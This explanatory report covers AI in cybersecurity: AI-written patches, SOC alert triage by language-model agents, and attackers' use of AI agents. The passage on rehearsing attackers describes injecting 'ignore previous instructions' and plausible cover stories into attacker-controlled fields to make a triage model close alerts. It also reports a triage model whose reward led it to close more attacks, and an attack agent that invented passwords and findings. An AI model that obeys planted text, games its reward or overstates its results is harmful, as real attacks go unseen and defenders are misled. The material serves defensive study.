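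Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated this test in February 2026 with ten combinations of agent and model, and the team checked all 630 patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33, but about a fifth of their passing patches were still wrong. The most common fault among all the wrong patches was changing how the program normally behaved.

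| Test | Passed the basic tests | Also held up to closer checks | Share of passing patches that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code in 2025, 63 flaws (Zhang and colleagues) | 84% | 52% | 62% |
| Best combinations in February 2026, the same 63 flaws (Team Atlanta) | about 89% | about 71% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, 112 bugs (Le and colleagues) | 90% | 61% | 67% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 213 harder flaws (Shen and colleagues) | 97% | 59% | 61% |

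The rows use different flaws and standards, so they don't form a trend. Newer models did better where researchers gave several generations the same test. In Le and colleagues' experiment, 44 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4.0's crash-stopping patches failed the developers' test, compared with 33 per cent of Opus 4.7's.

Suppose 80 per cent of the patches that pass the tests are right. A maintainer who installs ten of them without further checks has an 11 per cent chance that all ten are right (0.8^10). Asking the AI for more patches won't improve those odds if the maintainer has only the same tests to choose between them.

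### Patching systems in use

Google DeepMind's CodeMender is the best-known system that writes patches for real projects. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in its first six months it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Google DeepMind (2025) said at the time that human researchers reviewed every patch before sending it to a project. The 72 fixes therefore reflect the work of both the AI and its reviewers, and the number of drafts the reviewers rejected would be a better measure of the AI itself.

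Google Cloud now offers customers CodeMender to remove the delays caused by manual checking and patching, though it still keeps developers "in the loop". Google is also trying to help fix flaws found by OSS-Fuzz, its free testing service, which has reported tens of thousands of bugs since 2016. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) presents automated patches as a way to reduce the work these reports create for maintainers. The benefit will depend on how many patches a maintainer can accept without a long investigation.

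### What a bad update costs

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers' computers a small file describing suspicious behaviour to watch for. The file made CrowdStrike's software look for a 21st value where it had only 20, so the software read past the end of its data and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic checker, which also had a bug, had approved the file. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed.

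CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many affected computers kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction, so people had to repair them by hand. The file updated the software's detection rules rather than patching a vulnerability, and AI did not cause the failure. Still, the incident shows how much damage one plausible but wrong update can do when a company sends it to everyone at once.

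In November 2026 a series of outages drew attention to the same risk. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, collected what the organisations said about the causes:

| Date | Organisation | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | A server upgrade and a hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network |
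| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting its hardware systems |
| 17 November | Apple | An internal update |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Patching, according to the director of national intelligence |

The government said there was no sign that the outages were connected or that an attacker had caused them. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

The NSA's disruption is the only one of the five that an official has tied to flaws found with AI's help. In October, AI helped uncover serious vulnerabilities in PHP, which runs websites around the world, and this led to urgent calls for updates. Matishak (2026), in *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*, reports that the agency's internal network for classified messages was then disrupted for three days. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, said that patching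 after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". Several sources gave CBS News the same explanation. The NSA said only that the trouble came during "scheduled routine maintenance".

Clayton's remark doesn't establish whether the patch was faulty or the NSA's systems simply failed to restart, or whether haste was to blame. There is also no evidence that AI wrote the patch. If his account is right, AI contributed by finding real flaws, and that burden on defenders did not come from AI being wrong.

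The risk of an outage grows with the number of patches installed. Suppose each patch has a 0.5 per cent chance of causing one. An organisation that installs 20 patches a year has about a 10 per cent chance of at least one outage. If AI finds so many flaws that the organisation must install 200, the chance rises to 63 per cent, even though each patch is as safe as before.

### The patch gap

Delaying patches is also dangerous. During the *patch gap*, the time between a fix becoming public and a user installing it, anyone can compare the old code with the new and work out the flaw.

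AI makes this comparison easier. Grantham-Philips and colleagues describe a November 2026 report in which Google said that attackers were using language models and agents to work backwards from security patches to exploits. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told them that AI isn't quite as good at patching bugs as at exploiting them.

An attacker may not even need the patch. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the programming language OCaml, found that AI agents could discover an exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about", well before the public patch was available (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). The programmer Simon Willison commented that this seems incompatible with embargoes, in which a few developers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix.

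Madhavapeddy is an expert describing one case, so a less skilled attacker might need more than a rumour. As for the speed of real attacks, a reader of Schneier's blog wrote that attackers start probing within ten minutes of a proposed fix appearing in public, but gave no data. Another reader, citing a report called M-Trends, put the average time to exploit a vulnerability at minus seven days. If that is right, attacks start on average a week before the patch comes out, and installing patches faster would help only against attacks that come after it.

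Defenders often take weeks or months. Shen and colleagues cite an average of 52 days for companies to produce a fix in 2021, and Potter and colleagues noted that hospitals take an average of 471 days to put fixes in place. If an attacker needs one day, a hospital that cut its delay from 471 days to 30 would still be exposed for most of those 30 days.

Suppose a new patch has a 2 per cent chance of breaking the dental clinic's booking system, which would cost $20,000, and a week of testing would catch three-quarters of bad patches. Testing would then save $300 on average (0.02 × 0.75 × $20,000). If the chance of a break-in through the unpatched flaw is one in 10,000 each day, and a break-in would cost $200,000, a week's delay would cost $140 on average (7 × 0.0001 × $200,000), so the clinic should test first.

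Now suppose that AI makes exploits easier to write and the daily chance of a break-in rises to one in 1,000. A week's delay then costs $1,400 on average, so the clinic should install the patch at once. But if AI also writes the patch, and 10 per cent of such patches break the system, testing saves $1,500 and the two choices are nearly equal again. The clinic can expect to lose about $1,900 if it tests first and $2,000 if it installs at once, compared with $240 at the start ($140 for waiting and $100 for bad patches that testing misses).

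### Better tests and smaller releases

Defenders can reduce both costs. The easiest improvement is to test a patch against more than one crashing input. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, twenty minutes of automatic testing per flaw produced inputs that showed about one in six of the Codex patches that had stopped the original crash to be faulty. Zhang and colleagues found that the more accurate systems in DARPA's contest tried several crashing inputs, ran automatic tests on the patched program or had a model criticise the patch. One team, Shellphish, tested each patched program for five minutes and had every patch accepted, although it submitted few.

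These tests are better at finding flaws that are still open than functions that no longer work. Shen and colleagues could detect altered behaviour because they had a correct patch to compare with. A maintainer without one can compare the patched program with the old one, but a good patch sometimes changes the program's behaviour on purpose, so somebody has to decide which differences matter.

Running several agents also helps. Team Atlanta collected passing patches from different agents and had another model choose the best one for each flaw. This method matched or beat the best single agent, and three candidates worked about as well as ten.

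A *staged release* sends an update to a few computers first and to the rest only if those keep working. If CrowdStrike had started with 1 per cent of the computers that crashed and stopped there, 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. After the outage, CrowdStrike promised to release such files in stages. But staging leaves the last computers vulnerable for longer, and it catches only errors that somebody notices quickly. Microsoft had been deploying its network fix since the summer, but the hidden defect caused no trouble until November. A patch that leaves a flaw open without causing any visible problem would pass through every stage.

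*Rollback*, returning to the previous version, limits how long a bad update does damage. It works only if the computer can still start and receive instructions, which is why withdrawing CrowdStrike's file didn't repair the computers that had already crashed. Rolling back a security patch also reopens the flaw it fixed, which attackers may already know about. Madhavapeddy's proposals, according to a reader's summary under Schneier's post, include blocking known attacks in the network before they reach the unpatched software. The clinic could refuse outside requests for the faulty page until it had a patch it trusted, though patients would have to telephone for a few days.

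The most lasting remedy is to remove a whole class of flaws at once, as Anderson suggested in 2001 with his new compiler. Google reported in 2024 that memory-safety errors had fallen from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent, after it began writing new code in languages that prevent them. CodeMender's developers want it to rewrite existing code for the same purpose. AI systems did this on a small scale in DARPA's contest, where a program called shadowsocks had the same kind of memory error in five places. Three teams' systems patched instances for which they had no crashing input, because some of the systems had recognised the pattern and fixed it everywhere.

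The clinic's programmer could do something similar by putting the permission check in the one piece of code that fetches records, so it also covers the printable page and any page she adds later. She would then have one check to get right instead of dozens, but a mistake in it could lock out every patient at once.

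## How often may an AI that watches for intrusions be wrong?

Patches never cover every flaw, so organisations also watch for intruders. At the dental clinic's SOC, detection software raises alerts. A tier-1 analyst sees each alert first and decides whether to close it or pass it on, which is called triage. More experienced analysts investigate the alerts passed on to them, and if one turns out to be real, somebody responds, for example by locking an account or disconnecting a computer.

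Triage consists mostly of looking things up. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine at a university's SOC, where two of the researchers worked as analysts during a fourteen-month study. If an alert concerns a suspicious outside address, the analyst checks the address's reputation, searches the logs for the internal computer that contacted it, works out which device that was, and finds its owner, using a different system for each step. Deciding what the results mean takes only a small part of the time.

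Software has handled detection for decades, and language models now help with the later steps. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes 45 analysts who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. They used 31 per cent of these to understand or write commands and 22 per cent to write or edit text. Newer agents look things up themselves and draft the report, and some also close alerts. Microsoft sells an agent that sorts the emails employees report as phishing and closes those it classifies as harmless without showing them to an analyst, according to *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025).

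### Ten attacks in a million events

Suppose a SOC's software examines a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. The detector catches 99 per cent of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. On an average day it raises 9.9 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so its precision is about 1 per cent. If b is the base rate (the share of events that are malicious), t the share of malicious events the detector catches and f the share of harmless events it flags, then

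precision = bt / (bt + (1 − b)f)

Even if the detector caught all ten attacks, its precision would still be 1 per cent, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless events. Precision can't rise much unless the false alarm rate, f, falls. To reach 50 per cent, the detector could raise only about ten false alarms a day, so f would have to be about 0.001 per cent, or one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events.

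In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this argument to a small network with a million log records a day and two attempted intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. If a detector caught all of these traces and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, 66 per cent of the records it flagged would come from real intrusions. If it caught only 70 per cent of the traces, the share would still be 58 per cent. Studies of power stations and paper mills that Axelsson cites suggest that most operators have lost all trust in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. Burglars have long exploited this distrust, and Axelsson cites a 1948 source for the advice to tackle an alarm system during working hours, when staff are used to false alarms.

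If an analyst paid $100 an hour needs 12 minutes for each alert, each check costs $20. Checking the day's 1,010 alerts then takes about 200 hours, and each real attack costs about $2,040 to find. An attacker looking for a weak target may also be searching for something rare, but can stop at the first success.

The calculation treats each malicious event as a separate attack, which is too pessimistic when an intruder leaves several signs (the intruder's dilemma). If each intrusion leaves five signs and the detector's misses are independent, a detector that catches each sign only 40 per cent of the time still catches at least one in 92 per cent of intrusions (1 − 0.6^5). The SOC can therefore make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a version of this idea, without a language model, in a simulated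 company modelled on what Google has published about its own systems. With a limit of ten false alarms a day, linking signals about connected people, devices and programs raised the share of multi-system attacks found from 62 to 81 per cent.

### A second filter

A language model that sorts alerts acts as a second filter after the detector. In one of Canale's simulations, the detection software found 39 of 73 attacks. Google's Gemini 4 then read the alerts and cut the false ones from 32.7 to 3.3 a day, but it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 detected attacks. A cheaper Gemini model closed every alert for 17 of them.

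Older methods can miss far fewer attacks. *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes a commercial system that groups similar commands without a language model. Its developers report that it removes 82 per cent of false alerts and misclassifies at most 0.1 per cent of malicious ones.

Amazon Web Services also tested its own product, an AI agent, and reports that it missed few attacks. The test, *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues, 2026), used 794 cases built from past incidents. The agent recognised 97.1 per cent of the attacks and rejected 73.4 per cent of the false alarms. About 60 per cent of the cases were real attacks, so 84 per cent of the agent's warnings were right. In a security operations centre where real attacks are rare, most of its warnings would be wrong.

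*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) examines why AI agents miss attacks. The researchers replayed four days of recorded network activity and gave agents 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from an attack. The agents had to search the logs before deciding whether to close an alert. The researchers tested five common ways of organising this work, all with GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The best missed 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2 per cent.

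The agents often treated an empty search result as evidence that nothing was wrong. One of them closed 98.6 per cent of attack alerts when its searches found no records, but 30.3 per cent when at least one search found something. Asking an agent to review its own verdict led to more mistakes. In one arrangement, the review corrected 16 mistakes and introduced 79.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system that needs stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. One agent investigates and proposes a verdict, a second challenges it, and a third decides. With the same model, this system missed 3.1 per cent of attack alerts and wrongly escalated 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. In a smaller test, the first agent alone caught as many attack alerts as all three, and adding the other two reduced the false alarms from five to one. The better investigation therefore seems to have helped catch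 attacks more than the debate did.

But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from noisy scans of websites. The new system missed four of the five alerts from other stages of the attack, including one of the two in which the intruder gained higher privileges. Five alerts are too few to establish a rate, but these may be the alerts a SOC most needs to catch.

The table applies each system's error rates to the 9.9 true and 1,000 false alarms in the earlier example. The rates come from different data, so the table doesn't rank the systems.

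| Second filter | True alarms left | False alarms left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Amazon's agent (Begimher and colleagues) | 9.6 | 266 | 3% |
| Carbon Filter | 9.9 | 180 | 5% |
| Gemini 4 on its own (Canale) | 6.9 | 100 | 6% |
| Three-agent system (Tsegai and colleagues) | 9.6 | 12 | 45% |

The number of attacks a SOC can afford to miss depends on how much each one costs. Suppose a missed attack does $20,000 of damage on average. Each day, Gemini 4 would close about 900 alerts and save $18,000 of analysts' time, but it would miss three attacks, which would cost $60,000. To break even, it could miss no more than about one attack in eleven. The three-agent system would save nearly $20,000 a day, and its misses would cost about $6,000. If a missed attack cost only $2,000, because most attempts come to nothing, even Gemini 4 on its own would be worth using.

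It makes sense to close a single alert without checking it if the chance that it is real is below v/L, where v is the cost of checking and L is the loss from a missed attack. Here that is one in 1,000. Canale found that training can teach a model a very different threshold. In training, a small model earned one point for closing a false alarm and lost one for closing an attack. It earned half a point for sending an attack to an analyst and nothing for sending a false alarm. If the chance of an attack is p, closing the alert earns 1 − 2p on average and sending it on earns 0.5p, so closing earns more whenever p is below 40 per cent. Before training, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of alerts from attack types it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43 and 86 per cent across six training runs. Canale thinks the reward is a likely explanation for the increase but could not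 test this directly.

Canale proposes deciding in advance which alerts the model may close. Alerts that the detection software scores as very risky go straight to analysts, and the model may close others only if it states a confidence of at least 90 per cent. In three simulations with this rule and better detection software, 102 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of what Gemini 4 concluded. The model missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulations, it missed four attacks. Most of the attacks that the whole system missed never reached the model. The system found 88 per cent of attacks of the types its rules were tuned for, but only 17 per cent of other types.

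### Investigation without an answer key

After triage, an analyst has to work out what an intruder did. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025), by a group mostly from Microsoft, tests AI agents on this task with 589 test questions, which they must answer from the logs of eight simulated attacks on a fictional company. A right answer scored 1, and partial progress scored less. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, averaged 0.606.

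Retrying raised the score of GPT-4o, an older model, from 0.354 with one try to 0.563 with up to three. However, the agent tried again only when the scoring program marked its answer wrong, and a security operations center has no such program.

Models scored lower on multiple-choice tests. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tested models on 609 questions about the behaviour of malicious software and 588 about reports on attackers. An answer counted as right only if the model picked every correct option and no wrong one, so random guessing would score less than 2 per cent. Models got 23 to 34 per cent of the first set right and 43 to 53 per cent of the second. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers warn against using the scores to predict performance in a real security operations centre.

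High accuracy scores can also be misleading. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly sorted 34 of 35 alerts, or 97 per cent. But only five of the alerts were real attacks, and it missed one of them. A program that dismissed all 35 as false alarms would have scored 86 per cent.

An average score also doesn't show whether a model gives the same answer twice. The score of Amazon's agent varied by only 1 to 3 percentage points across ten runs of the whole test, but individual answers can vary much more. In *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026), researchers repeated log searches five times. Most gave identical results, but about 5 per cent were completely right in some runs and completely wrong in others. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) covers a related task, judging whether code is secure, and reports that recent Claude models gave their most common verdict about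 81 per cent of the time over ten runs. Amazon's security engineers also disagreed sometimes, giving the same triage verdict 94.2 per cent of the time.

When several AIs disagree about an alert, a SOC can escalate it if at least one of them flags it. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, the best of the five original approaches caught 134 of the 225 attack alerts. Escalating every alert flagged by any of the five would have caught 199, but would also have raised 143 false alarms. Repeating one approach and taking a majority vote missed 54.2 per cent of attack alerts.

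### When an analyst checks the AI

An analyst often sees the AI's verdict before deciding, so the error rate that matters is that of the analyst and the AI working together. Bono, who works for Microsoft, ran a randomised trial of the company's phishing agent with 167 outside analysts, each of whom sorted 25 emails. Those without AI caught 79 per cent of the malicious emails, and only 42 per cent of the emails they flagged were malicious. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts to see whether analysts would notice.

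| Planted error | Analysts who made the same mistake with the AI's verdict | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI calls a malicious email harmless | 46% | 17% |
| AI calls a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |

The first difference is large, and the second is small enough to be due to chance. A false reassurance from the AI made analysts much more likely to miss an attack.

Bono concludes that analysts needn't read emails the agent calls harmless, since they will mostly agree with it. Skipping those emails accounted for about 83 per cent of the gain in productivity. Analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute with a perfect agent, and about five times as many with an agent that caught 80 per cent of malicious emails and whose warnings were right 80 per cent of the time. But analysts caught 54 per cent of the malicious emails that the agent had called harmless. If an agent misses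 a fifth of malicious emails, having people read the ones it dismisses would cut the misses to about 9 per cent. Whether that is worth the time depends on how much harm a missed email does.

Another trial involving a vendor shows why the underlying figures matter. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, worked with Dropzone AI, which sells AI analysts, to test more than 140 people. Those with AI finished investigations 45 to 61 per cent faster and, according to the announcement, were 22 to 29 per cent more accurate. But Virtualization Review (2025), citing the same report, gives accuracy as 97 per cent with AI and 86 per cent without in one scenario, and 85 and 81 per cent in the other, which are relative gains of 13 and 5 per cent.

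In a smaller study of 58 people, researchers at Australia's national science agency found that working with a language model reduced false positives when people looked for phishing and false negatives when they looked for intrusions (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Expertise Gaps*).

Evidence from daily use is thinner. Banstola and colleagues built an AI companion for the university's SOC, and experienced analysts used it on real alerts for four months. They reused its output in more than 90 per cent of their closing reports. The heaviest users saved an estimated 30 to 50 per cent of the time analysts said the work took by hand. Reuse doesn't prove the output was right, especially since Bono's analysts so often accepted a false reassurance. Banstola's analysts relied on the companion more once it showed its evidence in a form they could easily check.

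### Advice and action

Banstola and colleagues' companion can search logs and look up addresses, but it can't change anything, so they write that a run that goes wrong "costs a wasted investigation". An AI that disconnects computers can do much more harm. If it wrongly isolates the receptionist's computer, the clinic works by telephone for an hour. The same mistake on a hospital's medication system could delay treatment, and in a factory it could stop production.

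Suppose an alert has a chance p of being a real attack. Acting on it prevents a loss L if it is real and does harm H if it isn't. Acting without further checks is worthwhile if pL is greater than (1 − p)H, which means

p > H / (L + H)

(The condition for a scammer to pursue a doubtful victim has the same form.) With L at $20,000:

| Action | Harm if the AI is wrong | Certainty needed |
|---|---|---|
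| Isolate one laptop for an hour | $200 | 1% |
| Isolate an important server, restored within minutes | $20,000 | 50% |
| Isolate the same server for a day | $2 million | 99% |

An AI that is right half the time could therefore isolate laptops by itself but should not cut off the server for a day. Making the action quick to reverse lowers the certainty it needs from 99 to 50 per cent without any improvement in the model. A bigger threatened loss has a similar effect: if the attack would itself cost $2 million, the day-long isolation also needs only 50 per cent. (Money is a poor measure when patients could be hurt.)

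The formula covers one action at a time, but a faulty rule could isolate every laptop in a company at once, much as a bad update can crash them all. A limit of ten isolations an hour would cap the harm at $2,000 an hour, but a person would have to lift it if a real outbreak required more.

Requiring approval for risky actions is only a partial safeguard. In Bono's trial, analysts accepted 54 per cent of the wrong "malicious" verdicts. If people who approve isolations do no better, they will stop only about half of the wrong ones. Approval also takes time, and at night an intruder may finish before anyone answers. Approval makes most sense for actions that are hard to undo.

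An alternative is to let the AI act while a person watches and can overrule it. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) describes a simulated SOC in which an AI assistant cut the share of false positives from 70 to 35 per cent. In one scenario involving an attack on a railway supply chain, the assistant could also take some actions itself, and analysts reversed blocks it was not meant to make. They could do this because they were watching and the blocks were easy to remove.

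The Computer Weekly opinion article *Why frontier AI must be stress-tested before CISOs trust it* (CISOs are heads of security) points out that a technically correct recommendation can still disrupt a business if nobody considers how the business works. For example, an AI may correctly detect an intruder on a factory's control server, but disconnecting the server during a production run could do more damage than watching the intruder for another hour.

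### Attackers who rehearse

The error rates so far describe attackers who do not know how the defence will react, but many can find out. In *The Problem with Automated Defenses*, Bejtlich (2009) argued that automated defences are the easiest to get past because an intruder can test attacks against them until one works. He had once worked in a laboratory that tested detection products in this way. He added that adapting a product to one organisation makes such testing harder but costs money.

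If a product blocks 99 per cent of the variants of an attack, an attacker who buys a copy and tests 300 variants on it will very probably find one that passes. If the victim's copy behaves the same way, that variant will then work against the victim on the first try. The 99 per cent figure still holds for attackers who don't test first.

Making a machine-learning system harder to fool can make it less accurate. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University explains that hardening a system often means stopping it from using certain patterns, some of which are useful for spotting attacks. CSET recommends combining different systems, including some that don't use machine learning, so that an attacker has to fool more than one.

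Language models add another weakness because they read text that attackers write. An intruder can choose a program's name, a command's wording or an email's contents, and the model may take that text into account. Planting an instruction such as "ignore previous instructions", the obvious trick, hardly ever worked in Canale's tests. It made the cheaper Gemini model close one case and Gemini 4 close none.

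Plausible lies worked better. Canale had a model invent text for the fields an attacker controls, check whether the triage model closed the alert, and try again if it hadn't. The cheaper triage model had already closed 19 of 46 attacks without any planted text. It closed 22 per cent of the rest after one attempt and 56 per cent within eight. Gemini 4 closed 17 per cent of its remaining cases after one attempt and no more after three further attempts. The successful texts were cover stories, such as a claim that a team had authorised a debugging program for an urgent repair. Telling the model to treat all such text as data doesn't solve this, since real employees leave similar notes.

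An intruder in a real network wouldn't normally see whether an alert had been closed, so these results favour the attacker somewhat. But an intruder with a copy of the triage system could rehearse the story beforehand. Having several alerts about each attack was the best defence in Canale's tests. With the complete system, an attacker with four rounds of feedback got Gemini 4 to close two alerts, but each of those attacks had set off another alert that the planted text couldn't reach.

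### What people miss

Human analysts also make mistakes, and many alerts never reach an analyst. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, cites a survey in which two-thirds of SOC teams couldn't keep up with their alerts, and adds that in many organisations nearly half go uninvestigated. *A Graph-Based Approach to Alert Contextualisation in Security Operations Centres* (2025) cites an earlier study that put the share of ignored alerts at 62 per cent. As an example of the possible consequences, *CORTEX* (2025) cites the breach of the American retailer Target, where security products had raised alerts that were lost among the others.

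Begimher and colleagues estimate that experienced analysts under time pressure recognise 85 to 90 per cent of real attacks. At 88 per cent, a SOC that reads a random half of its alerts would find 44 per cent of the attacks its detectors had flagged. If Gemini 4 first sorted the alerts on its own and lost 31 per cent of attacks, but left a queue short enough to read in full, the analysts would find 61 per cent. With the cheaper model, they would find 50 per cent. A SOC with enough people to read every alert would find 88 per cent without either model.

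So an AI that would be a poor choice for a well-staffed SOC could improve an overwhelmed one. The comparison slightly underrates the overwhelmed SOC, because its analysts don't choose alerts at random. If the half they read contains 80 per cent of the attacks, they find 70 per cent and do better without the AI.

An overwhelmed SOC could also let the AI rank the alerts without closing any. Analysts would start at the top and stop when they ran out of time. If the AI wrongly put an alert about a real attack at the bottom, analysts probably wouldn't read it, but on a quiet day they might still get to it.

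## How have attackers fared with AI that makes mistakes?

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and told the model it was helping a security firm to test defences. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of break-ins and estimates that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work.

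The model often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It reported obtaining passwords that didn't work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. So the operators had to check all its findings, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The checks seem to have been cheap, though. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, the model works for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. At $100 an hour, ten minutes of the person's time costs about $17. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the model's claims were false, but even if four out of five had been, checking would have cost only about $83 for each true one. An invented password is especially easy to check by trying to log in, although the failed login may show up in the victim's records. It takes longer to find out whether a supposedly secret document is already public.

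Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. If each target counts as a campaign, 30 targets required 120 to 180 decisions. At ten minutes each, one person could have made them all in 20 to 30 hours.

Anthropic doesn't say why most of the targets escaped. Some presumably had good defences, and the model's mistakes may have saved others. Anthropic also cut the operation short. The sustained activity eventually set off its detection systems, and over the next ten days it banned the accounts as it identified them. So an attacker who retries through a commercial AI service can be caught by the service as well as by the victim.

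Some AI errors did little to hinder the attacker in a cloud break-in on 28 November 2025. *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes how the attacker went from first access to administrator rights in eight minutes. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that the attacker's script tried account numbers that an AI had apparently invented, such as 123456789012. Those attempts failed, but the attack continued.

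### 440 print servers

PaperCut is software that schools and companies use to manage printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker publicly warned of two vulnerabilities that together let an outsider run commands on the print server. Four days later an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, began using AI agents to build an exploit. The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex software but used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

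GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers by running internet sensors for them to attack, reconstructed the campaign. The attacker tested the exploit in a private lab and broke into the first real victim just under four hours after starting. When the full campaign began the next morning, hundreds of agents got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. They eventually breached at least 440 systems, belonging to 395 identified organisations and some that GreyNoise couldn't name.

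| Stage reached | Systems | Share of the 440 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran commands on the print server | 440 | 100% | – |
| Took credentials | 280 | 64% | 64% |
| Took deeper secrets from the system or network | 147 | 33% | 53% |
| Gained full control of the network | 12 | 3% | 8% |

(GreyNoise's timeline also records full control at the first victim, in Australia, but its table lists none for that country. The last figure may therefore be 13.)

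The numbers fall at each step, as one would expect of a multi-step attack. But the last row isn't a success rate, because the attacker left many of the breached systems alone for days, apparently having more victims than time to deal with them. Where the attacker did gain full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. Gaining control was easiest when the print server already ran with the network's highest privileges, or when the victim had never installed a fix for two flaws from 2021.

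GreyNoise had been tracking the attacker's server since early July, when the attacker was using it against other companies' products. Tracking it did not prevent the campaign. A web firewall stopped the attacker at one target, but hundreds of others remained.

### Up to a hundred rounds

*Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, by the security company Blackpoint Cyber, describes the same campaign using the attackers' own files. Blackpoint had stopped an attack on a PaperCut server and traced it to a machine where the attackers had left their working directory open to anyone. Their tools could process 200 targets at once and retry those that failed for up to 100 more rounds, while keeping every success.

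Repeating the same attack is not much use when it fails for a fixed reason. The operators' notes from 1 September sort 291 failed targets by cause. In 161 cases the attack seemed to run but produced no output. In 60 it ran but could not create an administrator account, and in 56 the server refused a change to its settings. Most of the other 14 timed out. Seven of the 60 weren't running Windows, so the Windows command in the attack would have failed every time.

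The operators sorted the failures so they could retry each group with a different method, which made the next attempt less likely to fail for the same reason. For example, some servers accepted only encrypted connections. After a change to the code, the operators completed eight more targets in the next round.

The attack software also had bugs. One version made all the parallel attacks use the same network port, so they failed in large numbers. A later change removed an earlier fix, and a review had to restore it. A verifier recorded a success whenever a certain phrase appeared, but the phrase was also part of the software's own commands. This bug could have taken failed targets off the list as finished. The operators' workflow caught the mistake and began to require evidence of a real connection.

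The attacker had breached more than 223 systems by the end of 1 September, according to GreyNoise, and 440 by the end of the next day. Some of that increase came from retries and the rest from newly found targets. On 3 September, the operators still had 367 of the 398 systems on their list of those worth pursuing marked as failed or incomplete.

A person gave instructions and sometimes interrupted the work, and Blackpoint stresses that the campaign is "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation". An ordinary script can also retry an attack a hundred times, but somebody has to work out why it keeps failing. Blackpoint thinks AI's main contribution was to reduce that kind of work.

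### Victims in forbidden countries

The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, including China, Russia, most other former Soviet states, Brazil and South Africa. But GreyNoise's table lists 20 victims in eight of those countries: nine in South Africa, five in Brazil, and one each in China, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. One of the 12 complete takeovers was in South Africa.

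Neither company explains the list. Russian-speaking criminals often avoid victims in former Soviet countries so that the local police leave them alone. An attacker with hundreds of other targets can ignore a failed attack, but a break-in at the wrong organisation could end that arrangement, so the agents have to leave every forbidden target alone. If they came across 100 of them and had a 95 per cent chance of avoiding each one, the chance of no mistakes would be 0.6 per cent (0.95^100).

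GreyNoise doesn't know why the agents departed from the list, and the AI may not have been to blame. Blackpoint found that ordinary scripts did the filtering, using a database of internet address locations, and that the operators changed the list as they went along. The agents were later instructed in a note to keep Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe out of new target lists. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 victims, so the operators may have noticed the problem. There is no sign yet that it has harmed them.

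### An agent that breached nobody

On 30 July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published an analysis of a less successful campaign by a hacker based in Zhuhai, China. In May the hacker sent an AI agent an instruction over Telegram. The agent, which also used a DeepSeek model, then chose its own targets.

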